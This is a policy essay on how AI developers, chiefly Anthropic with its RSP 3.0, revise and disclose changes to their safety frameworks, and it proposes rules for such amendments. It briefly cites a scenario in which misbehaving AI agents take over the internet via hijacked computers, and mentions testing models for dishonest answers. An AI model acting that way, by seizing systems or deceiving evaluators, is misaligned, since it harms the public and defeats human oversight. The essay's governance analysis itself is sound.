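Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had earlier helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, defended the change. He argued that unilateral commitments had distorted the company's safety work and did not bind its rivals.

A team that must meet a fixed requirement by a fixed date will plausibly work on that requirement even when something else would reduce risk more. Anthropic reported a small example in 2024. Its rule that models be tested every three months had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones, so the company extended the interval to six months. A requirement that could halt the whole company would presumably distort priorities far more.

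The argument about rivals is that a pause by Anthropic alone could increase the total risk, because the danger depends on every developer. If others continued with weak safeguards, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models and some of its influence on policy.

A pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe only if it increased the risk from other companies' models by more than it reduced the risk from Anthropic's own. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, with 2 percentage points coming from Anthropic's models and 8 from everyone else's. If a pause removed Anthropic's 2 points, the others' share would have to rise above 10 for the total risk to increase. This could happen if Anthropic's safety research greatly reduces the risk from other companies' models, but the policy gives no figures.

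Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a US research organization, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic changed the policy openly before reaching ASL-4 and ASL-5, which is more honest than keeping the policy but defining those levels so loosely that it was sure to comply.

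### The case against

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and others objected that people had relied on the promise. An employee may have turned down another job because of it, and a lawmaker may have thought regulation less urgent. They cannot take back what they did in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has confirmed that such promises influence people. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that the company encouraged them to say so to the employers they had turned down.

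The reasons for the change were also foreseeable. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and none of them had to follow its policy. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Those reasons are strongest when rivals are close behind, so a promise that close competition can cancel offers little protection. As late as May 2025, Anthropic wrote of its required safeguards that "we believe these safeguards are achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it said it might be unable to implement the stronger ones alone.

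Anthropic replies that it had always called the policy a living document. This fairly answers anyone who relied on a particular test or deadline. It answers objections about the pause less well, because the company had introduced the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers could reasonably expect that commitment to stay even if the details changed.

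The defense shows that Anthropic could not responsibly guarantee ASL-5 security by itself, but not that the company had to stop treating a pause as the default. A policy could keep that default, make an exception for cases where rivals are reckless, and require the company to show that the exception applies. Version 3.0 instead requires evidence about rivals before any commitment to delay takes effect.

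### The events of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research, while the earlier assessment covers a single model.

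Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". A model that crossed it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which is designed to stop states from stealing a model. The current policy no longer requires ASL-4. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review if it heavily redacts the Risk Report covering that model, and the commitments that depend on rivals can apply.

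On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the company's actions voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

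Anthropic paused without a binding promise, which Karnofsky's side can cite in its favor. But nobody outside the company could have relied on this delay, and Anthropic can end it at any time. A six-week pause also gives little evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a much longer one.

### Measuring what developers leave out

People argued publicly about Version 3.0 because they noticed it. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader would learn about framework revisions from developers' own accounts of them. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with their redlines, changelogs and announcements. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

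A commitment is any statement that the developer will do something, from "must" down to "may". A change to one is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a test result

Rewording that changes none of the six is not a material change. Microsoft made a material change when it promised to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

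The study classified each material change as announced, partly announced or silent, based on the developer's account. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. For example, Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions would become rarer. A change is silent if the account doesn't refer to it at all.

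The silent revision rate has two versions:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It fully announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. This means 67% of the changes were not fully announced, including 31% that were not announced at all. Of the 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened, removed or relocated them and four strengthened them. The other 26 changes added new commitments.

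One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Zhu counted the end of the training pause as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was loosening its unilateral commitments as a group. The rate counts every change equally, regardless of importance. Although two-thirds of the changes were not fully identified, a reader of the announcement would have learned about the most important change.

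Across the eight revisions that came with some account other than a redline, the results were similar:

| | Number | Share of 392 material changes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partly announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

The strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate 30%. Longer accounts were not clearly better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and had an above-average strict rate. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to establish this.

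Redlines show changes most completely, since they mark every edit. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's revision of its safety framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes. The redline showed all five, but the written summaries published with it did not fully identify two of them. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification, but Zhu classed four of the five changes as weakenings.

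#### Did developers hide the weakenings?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu's count of weakenings includes changes that made a commitment weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share to 70%. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of these counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up about 48% of all changes.

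Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, although some of those revisions contained very few strengthenings.

Under the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% versus 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they less often made clear how the weakened commitment had changed. One would expect this pattern if companies describe their revisions favorably without concealing them outright. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the employees who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

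#### How reliable is the count?

The study's main weakness is that no second person coded the changes. Zhu designed the rules, made the first coding decisions with help from a Claude model and settled the disputed cases. Claude models also carried out the reliability checks. The models may share the same mistakes, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The strict rate for Anthropic's largest revision was slightly above the average, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

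Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Their agreement scores on announcement were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

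The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% during the study, after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate barely changed, from 67% to 64%. Developers' accounts probably do leave out a large share of the detail, but the lenient figure is probably not a precise measure. Nobody has applied the method to other kinds of company policy, so there is no way to tell whether 64% is unusually high. CDP asked companies about their climate targets every year, so the researchers who counted disappeared targets did not have to interpret texts in this way.

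### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Up to September 2026, when Zhu completed the collection, the other leading developers had accounted for their revisions in very different ways. OpenAI published a twelve-item changelog with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, but not that a commitment to continue outside research and government access had become discretionary. Google DeepMind described version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in a post that fully identified none of the 17 weakenings. One threshold had referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x". DeepMind dropped the number, but wrote in the post that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Its next revision, to 3.1, came with an itemized list and had the lowest strict rate in the study,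 48%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. One change replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Developers made some changes without issuing a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer published different text at the same address or under the same label, and two of these materially changed a commitment.

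### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their framework at least once a year, include a changelog with each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

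Neither rule prevents a developer from weakening its framework or requires it to list every commitment that changed. A developer could satisfy the California rule by explaining that it had made its safeguards more flexible, without identifying which ones. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign yet that it made developers' accounts more complete.

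SB 53's duty to justify changes may also not apply to the RSP, the document that people argue about, because Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and handles its legal duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. The compliance framework has a detailed changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

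Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, so that readers can check the list against the text. Making the list would take little work compared with writing the framework, and an auditor could use it to check whether the developer has kept its earlier promises as well as its current ones. The EU's AI Office could start on this without a new law, because it already receives every update from the developers that signed the code.

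A redline would not fully satisfy this duty, although Zhu argues that it would do so automatically. It shows which words have changed, but not which edits matter or whether they weaken a commitment, as the study acknowledges. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, a table of old and new commitments would be far more useful. The developer would still decide which changes were material, so it could omit one by calling it a clarification. Publishing a redline alongside the table would let readers catch this.

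## Which lessons carry over to amending AI safety policies?

The climate record is good evidence for rules that make a developer show what it changed and the status of each dropped commitment at the time. It is weaker evidence for rules about voting, because votes protected commitments only under fairly narrow conditions. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of climate pledges and AI safety frameworks, so it is worth checking first whether the two fail for the same reasons.

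### Where the comparison holds

With both net-zero pledges and AI safety policies, a company writes the promise itself, bears most of the cost of keeping it, and shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose a delay would cost an AI developer $1 billion and spare the world $10 billion in expected damage. If the developer would have suffered 1% of that damage, waiting saves it $100 million and costs it $1 billion. An oil company that cuts production faces the same kind of loss. Other incentives have to make up the difference, such as praise, recruits, pressure from investors or the threat of regulation.

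Companies receive much of the reward for a promise before it becomes expensive to keep. They got better press and higher environmental scores for announcing climate targets, and Jiang and colleagues found no general penalty for missing them. AI developers attract recruits with their safety promises, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged.

Rivals can also carry on when one company holds back. The Dutch appeal court doubted that ordering Shell to sell less fuel would reduce emissions, since competitors could take over the sales. Anthropic made a similar argument about pausing alone. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a company slowing down alone could not expect.

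### Where it breaks down

A climate target usually has a number and a date, while most AI commitments are conditional. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. That may not happen for years, and outsiders don't know when to check. Jiang and colleagues could count 320 disappeared targets because all of the targets they studied ended in 2020. AI commitments have no shared end date that would make a similar count possible.

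People can also disagree about whether the condition has been met. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of the early frameworks, including that they defined dangerous abilities loosely and had no clear mechanism for regular updates. For example, observers could reasonably differ on what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. A developer can weaken a commitment by requiring less of itself once the condition is met, or by making the condition harder to meet, for which the nearest equivalent at an oil company is changing the baseline.

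AI harm could also be sudden. Warming depends on accumulated emissions, so a company that weakens a target in 2023 and restores it in 2026 has done roughly three years of extra damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. If he is even roughly right, a check that relies on next year's annual report would come too late. But the speed of change is also a reason to let developers correct bad rules quickly. The UK's rule on shareholder dissent gives a company six months to report on its consultation, but Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026.

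There are also far fewer AI developers than companies with climate targets. One researcher, Zhu, traced the frameworks of twelve developers, while the study of 2020 targets needed data on 1,041 companies. Having so few developers makes them easier to monitor, but it also makes one developer's retreat matter more and leaves too few cases for the statistical tests that researchers ran on banks.

California and the EU already require AI developers to publish and explain changes to their safety frameworks, whereas the US rules on reporting progress towards climate targets never took effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford considers voluntary commitments a better starting point than people might think, but expects that stronger measures will soon be necessary. The disclosure requirements are a step towards such measures.

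#### What Anthropic's investors could do

BP's shareholders defeated the board's proposal in April 2026. Anthropic's public shareholders would usually be unable to do the same under the share structure in its October 2026 stock-market filing, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes:

| Share class | Who holds it | Voting power |
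|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders in part | At most 49.9% of the vote in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". One exception is when a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, in which case its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

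A supermajority rule would give public shareholders more power. If a proposal needed 75% of the votes, the founders' 50.1% would leave it 24.9 points short, so it would also need about half of the Class A votes. But shareholders have no vote on changes to Anthropic's safety policy, so a lesson from BP's shareholders has to be adapted for a different group of voters.

### A vote by someone other than management

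BP's board weakened the company's emissions aims twice, which it could do without shareholders' approval. The company's reporting duties survived because the board needed that approval to end them.

Other climate votes gave much less protection. Shell's shareholders voted only after the company had announced its weaker targets, and their vote could not bind the board. The members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance held a binding vote before the rules changed, but they had to follow those rules themselves, and 90% of the votes were for loosening them. A vote is therefore likely to protect a commitment only if it is binding, comes before the change, and is cast by people who don't stand to gain from a weaker policy.

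Few groups at an AI developer fit that description. Investors may profit from faster releases. Employees know the most about the risks, but many own shares. Anthropic's trust is a better candidate because the share it holds carries no economic rights. However, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the safety policy.

The trust's power to choose directors does not guarantee it control over amendments. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the filing. The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. If the other six directors split three to three, the chief executive would break the tie, so the three whom the trust had not chosen could, in principle, have outvoted the three it had. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders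 can't see who could change or dissolve the trust.

The main danger of a veto is that people who don't run the company could block a change it needs. BP's board had a similar worry in 2025, when it no longer believed in the plan that shareholders had approved. A trust could also make a safety policy worse by insisting on a test that no longer measures anything useful. The veto would be safer if it covered only a few central commitments, such as when to pause and how well to protect a model's weights, and if the trust had to publish its reasons for refusing a change. With those limits, the rule is worth adopting. Developers without such a trust could use a committee of independent directors, though directors who answer to ordinary shareholders would be a weaker check.

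### A higher bar for weakening than for strengthening

There is little evidence for requiring a supermajority. BP's proposal needed 75% of the vote and won less than half. The banking alliance required a two-thirds vote to tighten or loosen its commitment, and the looser rules passed easily. The required majority did not decide either result, although BP's 75% rule may have encouraged opponents to campaign.

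A high bar could also make developers more cautious about what they promise. A developer considering a promise to test its models every three months may as well make it if the interval is easy to lengthen later. If lengthening it would require a large majority, the developer will probably promise six months from the start, or say that it tests "regularly". Anthropic did lengthen its testing interval from three months to six, apparently for good reasons. A rule based only on whether a change weakens or strengthens the policy would have treated that change the same as removing the promise to pause.

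Setting different notice periods for strengthening and weakening a safety framework would work better than requiring different majorities. A developer could strengthen its framework immediately but give 30 days' notice before weakening it, so that employees, officials and outside researchers could object while the old commitment still applied. Anthropic currently only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

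A notice rule would need an exception for emergencies, when following the old text might be dangerous. Because developers could abuse that exception, they should have to explain each use publicly and restore the commitment if the outside body does not approve the change within the 30 days.

### A list of every change and its direction

The press reported few missed climate targets, and only ones that companies had already admitted. Zhu found that AI developers' own accounts of how they revised their safety policies also leave a lot out.

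A complete list of changes can still mislead readers. Anthropic's version 3.0 made 86 material changes, and a reader could easily miss the end of the pause commitment if it appeared as item 41, so the most important changes should come first. The developer would also decide how to label each change, and might call a weakening a clarification. Some changes strengthen the policy in one respect and weaken it in another, so the list needs a label for mixed cases.

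Anthropic already has people who could check such a list. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could verify whether it was following its safety commitments. By November, according to Amodei, it had begun working with them. Checking a list of changes against the old and new versions of a policy would add little to their work.

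Of the six rules, this one offers the most benefit relative to the burden it imposes. It would not prevent companies from weakening their policies, but it would help outsiders notice the changes and give them a chance to object.

### A report on each withdrawn commitment

Climate targets often disappeared when companies were behind on them, and most of the disappeared targets that researchers could check would have been missed. A company that withdraws a target without reporting its progress hides whether it was on track, even if it announces the withdrawal, as Air New Zealand did.

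Outsiders have the same difficulty with AI promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The study turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

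These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A score of zero could therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. The White House had not set up a way to find out which. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report six months after making their commitments, describing what they did about each one.

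For conditional commitments, a status report might seem pointless. If no model has met the condition, the developer could write "not triggered" and stop there. The report would have to cover a few more things to be useful:

- how close the developer's most capable model was to the threshold, including models still in training
- which of the required safeguards were ready
- whether the developer expected to cross the threshold in the next year

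A report on how close the developer was to breaking its own rule when it changed that rule would probably add more to existing law than any of the other disclosures. California requires a developer to justify a change, but the developer could do that by pointing to its rivals, without mentioning that it was a month away from breaking the rule. The developer could give sensitive security details to its outside evaluators instead of publishing them.

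### Conditions for revision, stated in advance

Some climate pledges included conditions, but most were too vague to be much use. The banks in the alliance said they expected governments to keep their own promises, but didn't specify which government failures would release the banks, or from which commitments. Four years later the alliance could cite "changing external circumstances" without having to show that any particular condition had been met.

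The White House commitments had a clearer condition. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and anyone can check whether a law is in force.

However, nobody can list every good reason for a revision in advance. Developers wrote the first frameworks in 2023 about models that did not exist yet, and they may well meet conditions they did not list. A listed condition would allow a quicker change. A company could still revise for an unlisted reason, but it should then have to use the slower route of outside approval and full notice.

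Conditions that depend on rivals are the hardest, because a developer rarely knows what is happening inside another company. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies define the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. If all developers tested for these skills, outsiders could compare their results and judge more easily whether a rival had crossed a threshold.

That would take time, so a policy also has to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a condition has been met. The commitment should then stay in force, since otherwise a developer would benefit from knowing little about its rivals. The rule is worth adopting only with that default. Anthropic's current policy takes the opposite approach to delays.

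### A company commitment that outlasts a joint pledge

Most of the big US banks kept their own climate targets when they left the alliance, at least at first. But nothing required them to, and Wells Fargo dropped its targets for financed emissions ten weeks after leaving.

AI companies' joint promises face the same risk. The 2023 White House commitments formally remained in place after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody monitors them, so it is hard to tell how much influence they still have. In September 2026, six companies signed a new voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project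 optimism and police yourselves." If the accord lapsed, the public could rely only on what each company had written into its own policy.

A company may object that it could afford the promise only because its rivals had made the same one. This is a good reason to let it drop costly commitments, such as a delay, but a poor reason to let it drop audits, testing and reports, which cost far less. Developers should therefore copy these cheaper obligations into their own frameworks permanently. The costly ones could continue for a year after a joint pledge ends, and the company could then revise them under its ordinary rules. Otherwise a developer could quickly escape a commitment by leaving the group, as banks could with a week's notice.

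### Could antitrust law stop a joint slowdown?

Texas and ten other states sued investors who had joined climate groups, and subscribers to AI services have now brought a similar case. Amodei's September 2026 essay prompted the AI case. It asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals on the same day.

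Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four developers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but their complaint says the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

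The judge in the Texas coal case let the claims go ahead partly because the investors had made public commitments and joined a climate initiative at about the same time. Leaders of three rival AI developers endorsing the same slowdown on the same day looks rather similar, although public support for an essay is weak evidence of a deal.

The AI developers could also find it harder than the banks to argue that they did no harm. The banking alliance seems to have changed lending very little. A successful AI slowdown would delay better models, which is the harm the subscribers allege, so the antitrust case against a slowdown pledge would be stronger the more it delayed them.

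A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, as a reason agencies and courts arguably cannot weigh safety against lost competition. Other experts thought ordinary antitrust analysis was already enough to tell real safety cooperation from an agreement to restrict competition.

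#### What protection is available

People have proposed several kinds of legal protection, and they would leave different risks open.

| Protection | Who would grant it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow waiver for safety conversations | Federal government | May not cover an agreement on pace |
| Broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown | Congress or regulators | Companies could use it to limit competition |
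| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Doesn't stop states or customers from suing |
| The same legal limits for every developer | Congress | Congress has to pass them |

Amodei asked for the narrow waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

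The request for an antitrust exemption has little support. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out new competitors (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

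The companies may not need an exemption for everything they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing legal avenues already give some protection to joint safety work. Sharing test methods probably carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date. But the climate cases suggest that a favorable letter from a federal agency would not be enough to protect an agreement on pace. Such a letter would not bind state attorneys general, who brought the coal lawsuit, or customers, who brought the AI one.

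Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because developers that obey the same law don't need an agreement among themselves. In November Amodei outlined a possible law that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

Until such a law exists, each developer is legally safer writing its own commitments and its own rules for changing them. A joint pledge that members could weaken only with the group's approval would protect the commitments better, but it would look more like an agreement between competitors. A promise that depends on what rivals do falls between the two. A developer that publicly offers to slow down if the others do could give a court some reason to treat the offer as an invitation to agree.

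### When a government wants fewer restrictions

Texas closed its reviews of several banks after they left the alliance, which shows that officials can reward companies for giving up a commitment. AI developers face similar pressure from a government that is also a customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

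That dispute is about how a customer uses a model, while a safety framework mostly governs when a developer builds or releases one, but officials could apply the same pressure over either. Requiring outside approval for changes would help a little, because management could truthfully reply that it can't drop the commitment alone, but officials could then pressure the trustees instead. A developer should therefore have to disclose, as far as the law allows, any government request that contributed to weakening its framework, so that readers don't mistake a concession for a change of mind about safety.

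### Applying the rules to Anthropic's change of February 2026

Suppose Anthropic had already adopted all six rules, with the limits suggested above, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0.

| Rule | What would have differed | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Outside vote | The trust would have had to consent to ending the pause commitment | Probably the result, since no objection from the trust is public |
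| Notice before weakening | Critics could have responded from late January | Rivals would still have been free to continue |
| List of changes | Readers would have learned of the 58 material changes that Anthropic did not fully announce | Anthropic had already explained that it was loosening its unilateral commitments |
| Status report | Readers would have known how close Anthropic was to needing the stricter ASL-4 safeguards | The safeguards would have been no nearer to completion |
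| Stated conditions | Anthropic would have had to show that a listed condition applied, or use the slower route | It would still have known little about its rivals' safeguards |
| Outlasting a joint pledge | Nothing, because the promise to pause was Anthropic's own | The whole outcome |

The notice period would have applied to only part of the new policy. Version 3.0 also added commitments, including regular Risk Reports, and these could have taken effect immediately. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports let the company signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Anthropic could have started on the reports in late January while keeping the old pause commitment in force until 24 February.

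A month of criticism before version 3.0 took effect might also have improved the text. Anthropic made two changes in April that it could have made beforehand. Early that month, five weeks after the policy took effect, it added a statement that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Later in the month, it gave the trust power to approve outside reviewers.

Outsiders would probably have learned the most from the status report. Anthropic argued in February that it might be unable to meet the higher security levels alone, but readers could not tell whether it would need them in a few months or in several years. In November the company said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but it had revised that threshold in the meantime, so the statement doesn't prove that the old promise would have applied. A report in February could have shown how close the company thought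 it was to needing the higher security levels.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under the rule on stated conditions, Anthropic could have used that exception quickly by showing that a particular rival fit that description. Instead, it changed what it would do by default before anyone had publicly shown that a rival fit it. That change would have required the slower route, and so the trust's consent. The trust might well have agreed, because people with no financial stake in the company could also accept the argument that a pause by one company could increase the total risk.
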